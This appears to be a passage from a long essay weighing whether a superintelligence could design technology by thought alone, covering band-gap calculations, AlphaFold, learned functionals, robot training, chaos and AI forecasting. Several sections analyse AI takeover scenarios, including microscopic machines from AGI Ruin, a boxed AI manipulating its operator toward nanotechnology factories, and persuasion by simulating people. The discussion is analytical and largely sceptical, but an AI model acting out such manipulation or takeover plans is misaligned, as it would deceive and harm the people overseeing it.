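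Most researchers would start with density functional theory, which replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point. On the grid above, the density takes 1,000 numbers no matter how many electrons there are. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact form of one term, the exchange-correlation functional, which accounts for the way electrons avoid one another. The simplest approximation, LDA, treats the electrons near each point as part of a uniform cloud. It is fast, but it predicts band gaps about half their true width. GW, a more accurate method, calculates how the other electrons rearrange themselves around each one.

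The cost of LDA grows as the cube of the number of electrons, and the cost of GW as the fourth power. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core supercomputer, and nothing else differs between the methods, the times are:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

These figures are rough because real programs differ in many other ways. A computer a thousand times faster would cut the 19,000 years to 19.

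Even GW's errors are well above 1%. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions of GW with measured band gaps. The best version was off by about 0.3 eV on average, whereas 1% of a typical 2 eV gap is 0.02 eV. The team could run that version only on crystals whose repeating unit has six atoms or fewer, and it finished on 101 of the 171 they tried. The whole project took several million processor hours.

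Some of the good results were partly luck. For diamond, the best version gave a gap of 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5 eV. It ignored the vibration of the atoms, which narrows the gap by about 0.4 eV, but a second error in the opposite direction almost cancelled this out. A designer could not rely on errors cancelling in a material that nobody had measured.

Laboratory measurements can also be wrong. For barium oxide, the calculation gave 4.07 eV and the measurement in the database was 4.8 eV. Großmann and colleagues found two older measurements of about 4.1 and 4.04 eV, and a note that the newer sample's surface was contaminated, so the calculation was probably right. *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps* (Carvalho, Marif and colleagues, 2026) found 249 materials with more than one published measurement. The highest and lowest values typically differed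 by 0.20 eV, so for many materials the existing records could not confirm a prediction to within 1%.

### Perfect crystals and real samples

These calculations describe a perfect crystal. Even an exact solution of Schrödinger's equation would not be enough to give the precise band gap of a particular lump of silicon, because the gap depends on the lump's temperature and on the unknown amounts of impurities and defects in it. Someone has to measure these, as with the patient's liver enzymes.

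Copper sulphide is an extreme case. According to Großmann and colleagues, a calculation for one perfect form of the crystal gives no band gap, but experimenters report one of 1.1 to 1.2 eV. In real samples, some atoms are missing and the others sit slightly out of place, and small displacements are enough to open a gap.

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by controlling how the material is made. Chip manufacturers purify silicon so thoroughly that it behaves much like the ideal crystal. But people had to develop the purification process and still have to check each batch.

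### A better idea instead of a bigger computer

A superintelligence would presumably find better methods than physicists have, so the computing power that today's methods need doesn't limit what it could calculate. A recent result on nitrogenase, the enzyme bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, supports this. The cluster at the enzyme's centre includes seven iron atoms and one molybdenum atom. An exact description of a standard model of the cluster could take up to 2¹⁵² numbers, about 6 × 10⁴⁵. Researchers had suggested that ordinary computers could never handle it, and made it a standard test problem for future quantum computers. One earlier attempt on an ordinary computer was probably off by about 63 kcal/mol.

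Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, estimated the model's energy to within about 1 kcal/mol on ordinary computers. They realised that the model has a great many competing states but that each is fairly simple, so they ranked the candidates with hundreds of calculations that needed little computing power and ran more demanding ones only on the best few. Their idea mattered more than the hardware, and a superintelligence would have more such ideas.

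The calculation still depended on experiments. The atomic positions came from X-ray measurements, and Zhai and colleagues relied on other laboratory measurements for the cluster's total electric charge. They also write that the standard model does not quantitatively describe the real cluster, because it leaves out the surrounding protein and the movement of the atoms. Many features of the result remained in their more detailed models.

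### Protein folding

Protein folding is the best-known case of AI avoiding a calculation that looked impossible. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. To simulate the folding from the laws of physics, a computer has to recalculate the forces about once for every femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) of simulated time. A protein that folds in a millisecond would need a trillion steps. At one second per step, that would take about 32,000 years.

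Yudkowsky recalls that people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. He had claimed only that it could do so for a few proteins chosen because they fold predictably, and he thought this was the hardest step toward nanotechnology. He says a sceptic who reasoned from the difficulty of the physics would have concluded that AlphaFold was impossible. Yet AI far short of superintelligence predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general, which was more than he had claimed.

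In 2020, AlphaFold 2, from the AI company DeepMind, entered a blind test in which teams predicted the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. Laboratories had measured these shapes but not yet published them. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

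AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from patterns in data rather than by simulating how the protein folds. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 170,000 structures, nearly all measured by experiment over some fifty years. It also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other, so AlphaFold can use the pattern of mutations to infer which parts of the chain are close together.

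Yudkowsky can fairly conclude that how much computing an exact calculation takes doesn't tell us how hard it is to make a useful prediction. AlphaFold makes useful predictions without the exact calculation, and a superintelligence might do the same for other problems. His critics can fairly conclude that AlphaFold made further measurements unnecessary only after biologists had made a great many. Nobody has a similar archive of measurements for the parts of a machine that has never existed. AlphaFold also predicts only the shape of a protein, which is far from enough to predict how a cell responds to a change in one of its genes or whether a drug harms the liver.

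The critics have more trouble answering his original claim, which was about proteins chosen for their predictability. A designer who needs one working protein can ignore all the proteins whose folding is hard to predict.

### Learning from calculations instead of measurements

If slow, accurate calculations could replace measurements, a superintelligence could build its own archive of data. Chemists already do this on a small scale. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network called Skala to supply the unknown term in density functional theory. They trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which they had computed with a slow, accurate method. On a standard set of chemistry problems, Skala's weighted average error was 2.80 kcal/mol, compared with 3.23 for the best of the conventional approximations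 they list that need more computation.

An error of 1 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier changes its predicted speed at room temperature about fivefold. Skala's average error on one set of barriers was 1.75 kcal/mol, or a factor of about 19 in speed. That accuracy may be enough to distinguish a reaction that takes a second from one that takes a year, but not to tell which of two similar reactions is faster.

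Skala is also less reliable where it lacked suitable training data. Its average error on 200 small molecules was 1.23 kcal/mol. For the 183 molecules whose electrons the slow method handles well, the average was 0.92, which implies an average of about 4.6 for the other 17. The slow method isn't dependable for molecules like those 17, so producing more data with it would not fix the problem.

An earlier learned functional from DeepMind, DM21 (2021), had a similar problem. It did well on standard tests of small molecules, but when other chemists tried it on compounds of metals such as iron, about 30% of the calculations failed to converge on an answer. *Beyond the Ground State* (2026) cites these failures as a reason to test learned functionals carefully outside their training range.

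One functional has passed a demanding test of this kind. Carbon monoxide sticks to platinum, a metal used in catalysts. Standard approximations predict that the molecule settles in the hollows between platinum atoms, but experiments find it on top of single atoms. In *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*, Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a functional on calculations for molecules and several metals, without any data on solid platinum or its surface, and it predicted the correct site. Their method also accurately predicted how strongly the molecule sticks and the spacing between platinum atoms.

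This is good evidence that rules learned on some materials can apply to another. But the physicists knew the right answer when they chose the test, and platinum has much in common with the metals in the training data.

Other learned approximations leave out the electrons and predict the forces between atoms directly. Researchers train these interatomic potentials on density functional calculations. For a molecule the size of aspirin, a few hundred very accurate calculations can be enough, and a laptop can then run simulations that used to need a supercomputer. The results are only as good as the training calculations. That is also true of the method in *All-electron machine-learned orbital-free density functional for periodic CHNO systems* (2026), which does model electrons. It reproduced the energies of 6,211 crystals outside its training set to within about 0.16 kcal/mol per atom on average,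 but those energies came from a standard approximation, so the method would repeat that approximation's mistakes.

### Correcting simulations with measurements

Carvalho and colleagues trained a neural network on the difference between band gaps from fast calculations and measured values. On a set of 132 materials, the correction reduced the average error of a fast method from 1.13 to 0.41 eV. The GW calculations had an error of 0.28 eV but took at least a thousand times as much computation. The network's average error is somewhat understated because it had trained on over a quarter of the 132 materials. On the rest, its error was 0.48 eV.

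That is accurate enough to narrow a search. Solar cells work best with band gaps between about 1.0 and 1.5 eV. Of 73 materials with measured gaps in that range, the corrected calculations placed 31 there, so a laboratory using the calculations to look for solar materials would find some good ones but miss more than half.

When Carvalho and colleagues added thousands of less reliable measurements, most of which a program had extracted from published articles, the predictions got worse. A superintelligence could probably judge better than that program which measurements to trust, so it might predict more accurately from the same literature.

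*Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained only on computed band gaps made large errors when predicting measured ones. Training on computed gaps first, then on measured ones, helped when few measurements were available. But errors rose when the researchers tested a network on a family of materials it had not seen. In the two hardest families, the computed data made the predictions worse, possibly because the networks had learned the errors in the calculations.

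Whether a superintelligence could design an unfamiliar molecular machine by simulation depends partly on where it could get trustworthy training data. A nanotechnologist who argues that laboratory work is unavoidable says that calculations accurate enough for the necessary reactions are far too slow to provide it. The near-exact results of Jiang and colleagues weaken this argument, since a designer could train a faster method on many molecules of up to 12 atoms. The argument still has some force because some effects appear only in larger structures. For example, the atoms on a silicon surface rearrange themselves in patterns that a few isolated atoms would not reveal. A designer might simulate such effects correctly, but would find it hard to know this without comparing the simulation with a real surface. Published measurements would be enough for silicon, but someone would have to make a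 new kind of surface before measuring it.

### AI-proposed materials

DeepMind has also used AI to propose new crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called GNoME that suggested 2.2 million structures, of which about 380,000 remained on its final list of stable materials. Experimenters had independently made 736 of the structures. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others. The predictions also don't include instructions for making the materials.

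Researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, tried to make predicted materials automatically. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) originally reported that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. In *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic materials prediction and autonomous synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the published measurements and concluded that none of the materials was new. The calculations had assumed that each element occupied its own positions in the crystal, but they thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials in which different elements are mixed at random over the same positions.

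The A-Lab shows how an error in a simulation can go undetected in an experiment. Its software compared each product with the predicted crystal and accepted a match that human specialists rejected. A superintelligence would probably analyse the measurements better than the A-Lab's software did, but it would still need them to discover that the atoms were disordered.

### Newly designed proteins

Protein designers have a better record. They often design binders, as Claude did, and count how many stick to their targets in the first laboratory test. In *Design of protein-binding proteins from the target structure alone*, Cao, Coventry and colleagues (2022) tested tens of thousands of designs for each target, and fewer than 1% worked. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023) generated designs with a neural network and tested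 95 for each of five targets. About 19% worked. In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025) report an average success rate of about 46% over 12 targets, with rates for single targets between 10% and 100%.

The three groups used different targets and different standards for what counts as binding, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But a rise from under 1% to nearly half in three years is strong evidence that better computation can replace much trial and error. The designers could propose something that worked without first running new experiments on each target, though they relied on networks trained on the Protein Data Bank, including AlphaFold.

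Binding to a target is one of the simpler things a protein can do. The proteins in Yudkowsky's scenario would also have to assemble themselves into a working factory, and a laboratory's success rate for binders is weak evidence of how often that would succeed.

### Robots trained in simulation

Yudkowsky and Soares cite robots that learn to move in simulation as an example of thought replacing tests. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a neural network that engineers trained entirely in simulation to control a robot hand. They could not model the friction and flexibility of a real hand exactly, so they varied these and many other properties at random. The network had to learn to cope with all the variations, one of which was likely to resemble reality. Putting two clocks on a satellite is the same strategy, since it also prepares for more than one possibility.

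The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts from moderately scrambled positions and in 20% from the hardest. Those rates are remarkable for a network that had never trained with a real cube, but they would be too low for a plan that allowed only one attempt.

Engineers have since obtained better results by adding a small amount of real data to simulation. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a racing drone called Swift mostly in simulation. They then recorded how a real drone's flight differed from the simulated one, corrected the simulator and continued the training. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

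Robots are also a favourable case for simulation. Engineers have understood the mechanics of rigid bodies for centuries, they can measure a drone's weight and thrust beforehand, and they can crash it and try again. Swift corrects its course many times a second, so small errors in the simulator have little time to build up. A molecular machine that could sense and correct its errors would have the same advantage, but its designer would first have to get the sensors to work.

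## Chaotic systems, human behaviour and the limits of forecasting

The racing drone Swift had to predict only a fraction of a second ahead before its sensors provided new data. Longer forecasts are harder, and in a chaotic system they soon become impossible, because any error in the starting state grows exponentially. A superintelligence would have to deal with several systems that are or may be chaotic, such as the weather, so some writers argue that chaos limits what any mind could do.

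### Twelve bounces

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023), who studies the future of AI at AI Impacts, makes the argument with three round disks at the top of a pinball table. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gap between any two is 5 cm. To simplify the game, Heninger makes the table flat and frictionless. The ball bounces off each disk like light off a mirror and never slows down.

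Suppose two balls travel side by side towards a disk, a tiny distance d apart. They hit it at slightly different points, and because the disk is curved, its surface faces a slightly different direction at each point. If the disk has radius R, the two directions differ by an angle of at least d/R (in radians). Bouncing doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they have travelled the distance L to the next disk, the gap between them is at least

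2 × L × d / R = 2 × 5 × d / 2 = 5d.

Each further bounce multiplies the gap by at least five. A gap of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 cm after twelve bounces, since 5¹² is about 244 million. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk head-on, the other misses it.

More intelligence would not help, because the rules of the game are already known and simple. A student could trace the whole path with a ruler and compass if given the exact starting position, but the student doesn't know the later decimal places of that position and cannot work them out by reasoning.

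Better measurement helps only a little. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre lets someone predict about three of the ball's bounces. An instrument a million times more accurate, able to locate the ball to within the width of an atom, adds only about nine more. Heninger and Johnson (2023) call these logarithmic returns in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, because a forecaster has to multiply the accuracy of the measurement each time to extend the forecast by the same amount.

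Heninger also says that nobody could place the ball more precisely than an atom's width, even in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how exactly an object can have both a position and a speed. That limit is too strict for something as heavy as an 80-gram pinball, for which the principle allows an error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ m, ten million times smaller than an atom. The jiggling of atoms in the ball and the disks would spoil a forecast long before an error that small mattered. But the correction hardly affects his argument, since an error of 10⁻¹⁷ m still grows to 2.4 cm after 22 bounces.

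### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-studied chaotic system. Meteorologists have long believed that day-by day forecasts are impossible beyond about two weeks, and they usually credit this limit to Edward Lorenz, who described the butterfly effect. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. In an early computer model of the atmosphere, errors doubled every five days, and extrapolating from this gave the two-week limit.

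In 1969, Lorenz gave a reason why better measurement might never extend forecasts past some limit. He argued that small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones, unlike in the pinball game, where errors of every size grow at the same rate. An error in the wind around one thundercloud can double within hours, while an error the size of a storm system takes days. Each improvement in measurement therefore adds less time to the forecast than the one before. If the first improvement added a day, the second half a day, the third a quarter and so on, an endless series of improvements would add only two days.

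Estimates of the limit have since risen somewhat. Vonich and Hakim cite one study in which cutting today's measurement errors to a tenth would make forecasts useful for about 15 days in the mid-latitudes. In other simulations that began with almost no error, forecasts stayed useful for 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics.

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, and they beat the best conventional forecasts on many measures for up to ten days. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate was based on searching the records for a day almost identical to today. Neural networks work differently, so it was a poor guide to how much data they would need, just as the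 computation needed to simulate protein folding was a poor guide to how much AlphaFold would need.

However, AI has not extended the range of useful forecasts by much. A model that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained stayed useful for 9.1 days. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026), Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues ran nine leading models for a simulated year. Such models do well for up to about 15 days, but beyond that they often produce impossible values, drift from a realistic climate or lose track of the seasons.

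AI weather models also lack the butterfly effect. When researchers start one twice from almost identical weather, the two forecasts separate much more slowly than in a physics-based model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that this happens because coarse training data leave out the small, fast motions through which errors spread, so it need not mean that the atmosphere is more predictable than Lorenz thought. The models still learn the average effect of those motions, which makes them accurate for the first week or so. The team ran four versions of an AI model called Pangu-Weather. In the version that moves forward 24 hours at a time, small errors grew slowly and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. In the version that moves one hour at a time, small errors grew rapidly, much as they do in physics-based models, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

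Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer AI models that each produce many possible forecasts at once. The evidence is limited because the tests used a single starting date and five-day runs. Only one of the four began with much smaller fine-scale differences between its forecasts than the physics-based model had, and those differences did not grow as they should have.

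Vonich and Hakim present the most direct challenge to the two-week limit. They ran GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of 61 runs with more precise arithmetic, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33.

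No forecaster could have done this in advance, because the method uses the following weeks' weather to work out today's. Some of the adjustments seem to have made up for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, the four-day forecast error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The researchers suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems less than meteorologists believe. That is possible, but small errors do not grow rapidly in GraphCast or other AI models, so GraphCast's success cannot show that the same is true of the real atmosphere. The two-week figure is less certain than the pinball calculation, though nobody has shown how to forecast 30 days ahead without already knowing the outcome.

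### Forecasting averages and avoiding chaos

A forecaster can predict that next March in Paris will be cooler than July without knowing whether it will rain on 7 March. Heninger and Johnson accept that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as its averages and how often extremes occur, and that a superintelligence might do this better. They make exceptions for systems that can settle into any of several patterns of behaviour depending on how they start, and for systems whose statistics change unpredictably.

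Choosing what to forecast can also help beyond the two-week limit. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained an AI model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather and ignore the fine detail. The model roughly matched the leading European physics-based system between two weeks and two months ahead, and did better on several measures in weeks five and six.

A second reply to Heninger is that professional pinball players score consistently without predicting twelve bounces. Critics offer them as a counterexample to his claim that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. By his own account, professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. They mostly keep it away from the disks, where its path is chaotic. The calculation shows a limit on how far anyone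 can forecast the ball's path between the disks, not on how many points a player can score.

### Steering instead of forecasting

The strongest reply is that an agent that keeps correcting its course does not need a long forecast. Suppose a player had a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre and an electromagnet under the table that could nudge the steel ball after every bounce. The error in the ball's position would grow to around half a millimetre by the next disk. The player could then measure again, correct the path, and repeat this for 100 bounces. To predict the same 100 bounces from the start, the player would need to know the ball's position to within about 3 × 10⁻⁷² m.

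Engineers already control unstable systems in this way. In experimental fusion reactors, fast control systems adjust magnetic fields to hold a turbulent, very hot gas in place. Sensitivity to small changes can help a controller, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect. But the controller has to keep making corrections. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their methods daily as new errors grew.

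Continual correction requires continual feedback from the world, because the player with the magnet has to see where each nudge sent the ball before choosing the next one. The steering reply therefore supports the view that a superintelligence could reach its goals despite chaos, but not the claim that thought can replace observation. It fits best with the view that a superintelligence would still need to learn from the world but could do so quickly and with few resources.

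Getting feedback during a task is different from having tried the task before. A spacecraft can reach Mars on its first flight because controllers measure its position along the way and correct its course. They can correct it because they already know what firing an engine will do. A doctor adjusting the dose of a new blood pressure drug also gets feedback, but if nobody knows how the drug affects the liver, the first adjustments are experiments.

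Steering also takes time and can be noticed. If the microscopic machines in *AGI Ruin* behaved unexpectedly after their release, their designer could correct them only if they could report back and receive instructions. People who noticed the machines would also adjust their own plans. A plan that needs many corrections against alert opponents is harder than keeping a ball in the air, because the opponents actively work against it.

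### Brains and persuasion

AI Impacts also applies chaos theory to people. It describes stories in which an AI in a sealed computer makes a remark to its operator. The remark slightly changes the operator's tone of voice with the next person they meet, which starts a chain of events that ends in factories for deadly nanotechnology. AI Impacts calls this sort of plan ridiculous, because somewhere along the chain the outcome will depend on something chaotic. That seems right for a plan that relies on a single remark, but an AI that could keep talking to people could correct its plan along the way.

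The argument about brains is less certain. Single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some conditions, and errors in predicting them typically grow large in less than a second. AI Impacts infers that even the most accurate physically possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second, at least in its chaotic behaviour. If so, a superintelligence could not try out a thousand arguments on a simulated person and use the one that worked. AI Impacts thinks the limit on persuasion is plausibly fairly low, but says it has not checked this against the most effective brainwashing people already carry out.

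Chaotic activity in neurons does not necessarily make a person's decisions chaotic. People give the same answer every time they are asked their name, though their neurons never fire in exactly the same way twice. Heninger and Johnson say it is still unknown whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty into different behaviour, but they think this probably makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable.

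Persuasion rarely requires an exact prediction. A fraudster who emails a million people only needs to know that about one in a thousand will reply. A salesperson who watches a customer's face can change the pitch halfway through. Chaos would be more of a problem for a plan that depended on a particular guard opening a particular door when first asked.

### Intelligence and long-term goals

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. According to AI Impacts' summary of their argument, detailed prediction is possible over short periods, and a better mind can make use of it. Over long periods, the best anyone can do is follow rules of thumb, which takes less skill. As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members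 of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that humans using narrow AI systems, which each do only a limited kind of task, could compete with a superintelligence.

AI Impacts agrees that the argument points to something real but thinks the conclusion is probably wrong. How chaotic or complex the system is matters, as does how far ahead someone plans. Skill still matters in a chaotic system because good rules of thumb are hard to find, though extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns. Chief executives may also need charm, which companies might have to trade off against intelligence when choosing one.

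The Swedish data are also a poor guide to superintelligence because they describe who gets a job rather than who does it well, and voters might choose mayors for reasons unrelated to competence. Like Kelly's comparison of scientists, the data cover only the narrow range of human ability.

### Chaotic or only hard so far

If a system is chaotic and can be measured only with limited precision, no mind can forecast its details beyond a certain time. Scientists have proved that some idealised systems are chaotic, and they have good evidence that moving fluids such as the atmosphere are too. AI Impacts suspects that traffic, food webs and markets are sometimes chaotic, but this is difficult to prove.

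Earthquakes are hard to predict because seismologists can't easily measure what is happening inside a fault, and because the rock breaks so quickly after building up strain for so long. Better instruments might help with measurement. The slow movement of rock deep in the Earth may also be chaotic, but AI Impacts thinks errors in predicting it would take at least 100,000 years to grow large, so chaos there would not prevent a forecast for the next decade. In markets, traders act on the patterns they find, which tends to make the patterns disappear. Higher intelligence could give one trader an advantage, but that advantage would be smaller if the others were equally intelligent.

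It is less clear whether a child's life is predictable. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 teams of researchers data on more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 variables collected between each child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best predictions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well.

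These results, published in 2020, are evidence that better methods would not have predicted much more from that survey, because teams using many different techniques tended to go wrong on the same families. The results don't show that life outcomes are chaotic. The survey may have missed things that matter, such as a helpful neighbour or a parent's illness when the child was twelve, and roughly 2,000 families with known outcomes is a small sample for learning how 13,000 variables interact. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence with richer records would do much better or would find that chance events after the age of nine decide most of the outcome.

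A 2015 study cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* is better evidence that world events are more predictable than most people's forecasts suggest. In the study, superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting competitions, could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If chaos had limited the ordinary forecasters to 60 days, skill alone could not have extended the forecast fivefold.

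### How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

AI systems have recently caught up with many of the best human forecasters. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters still led, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered topics such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

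The other main test is ForecastBench, which scores AI systems' forecasts of events that have not happened yet. Its questions come from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics, and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In April, superforecasters still led the highest-scoring AI on the market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, a system from Cassi AI ranked above them on those questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, but that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

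Neither test settles whether AI systems forecast better than the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with an old human record. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute admits the same weakness. The Metaculus Cup uses current human forecasts, though its entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

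Market questions have a further problem, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 forecasters, found none that reliably beat the price after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Copying the price would have done about as well as either, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence of independent foresight.

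Even so, the AI systems' progress is impressive, and much of it comes from reading more than people can. Telling the Future describes one system that read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. It can do in half an hour research that would take the forecaster a week. This gain comes from existing data and passive observation, without experiments. But Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't expect AI to forecast elections meaningfully better than trained humans, could still be right, because a system can match superforecasters without greatly exceeding them.

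To make a plan, a superintelligence would also have to predict what would happen if it took a certain action, whereas most tournament questions are only about what will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. As with the hospital's records, even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner about causes. For instance, a bad economy might bring in a new government and then continue, so a forecast that the economy will be bad if the government changes would be correct even though the change didn't cause it.

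Long-range forecasts are even less tested, because researchers would have to wait years for the answers. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, so a superintelligence's effects might be especially hard to predict from past patterns.

The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what difference it makes. They can repeat this as often as they like and compare the outcomes with an AI's forecast. They cannot rerun a real election this way, so a good score in Freeciv would not establish how well the AI could predict the effects of its actions on real people.

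## How scientific predictions fared when they were tested

Tournament forecasters mostly predict events they cannot influence. Scientists more often predict what they will find if they look somewhere, or what will happen if they intervene. In drug development and website design, the two fields below where people have counted the results, most such predictions fail.

### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted. *Towards Strong AI* (2024) lists observational error and an undiscovered planet further out among the explanations astronomers considered. Some suspected that Newton's law failed so far from the Sun. The French mathematician Urbain Le Verrier rejected every proposed explanation except the unseen planet and calculated where it had to be. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) reports that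 his manuscripts run to about 1,300 pages, apparently all in his own hand. John Couch Adams, in Cambridge, independently reached a similar answer by much the same method.

Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position using only old sightings of Uranus and the known law of gravity, and sent the result to the Berlin Observatory. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest, working there, found the planet within one degree of the predicted position, according to *The History of Astrometry* (2012). They confirmed the prediction with one night of passive observation.

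Le Verrier correctly predicted Neptune's direction but got its orbit wrong. He put its average distance from the Sun at about 36 times the Earth's, when it is actually 30. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce at first argued that Neptune was not the planet that had disturbed Uranus, which would have made the discovery a lucky accident. He changed his mind after calculating Neptune's mass from the motion of its moon, according to *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016). Le Verrier's and Adams's orbits were close to the real one over the stretch that mattered for Uranus, so they were accurate enough to aim a telescope in 1846, but they would have given a poor estimate of Neptune's position a century later.

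In 1859, Le Verrier tried to explain an anomalous shift in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing one or more small bodies between Mercury and the Sun. That year an amateur astronomer reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier announced a new planet, Vulcan. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) gives his figures for its distance from the Sun, about a seventh of the Earth's, and its mass, about a seventeenth of Mercury's. Such a planet would circle the Sun every 19 days. But it would have accounted for less than one of the 43 arcseconds per century that needed explaining, so many more like it would have been needed.

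Le Verrier proposed the planet Vulcan to explain an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, and he died in 1877 still convinced that it existed. Astronomers looked for it during eclipses, when the Moon blocks the Sun's glare. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) mentions numerous claimed sightings, and expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908 that went partly to search for Vulcan. Charles Perrine concluded from eclipse photographs that there was probably no sizeable body near the Sun. According to *A Search for Vulcanoids with the STEREO Heliospheric Imager* (2013), later eclipse photographs extended the search to objects about 16 times fainter. In 1915, general relativity accounted for the whole unexplained shift without a planet.

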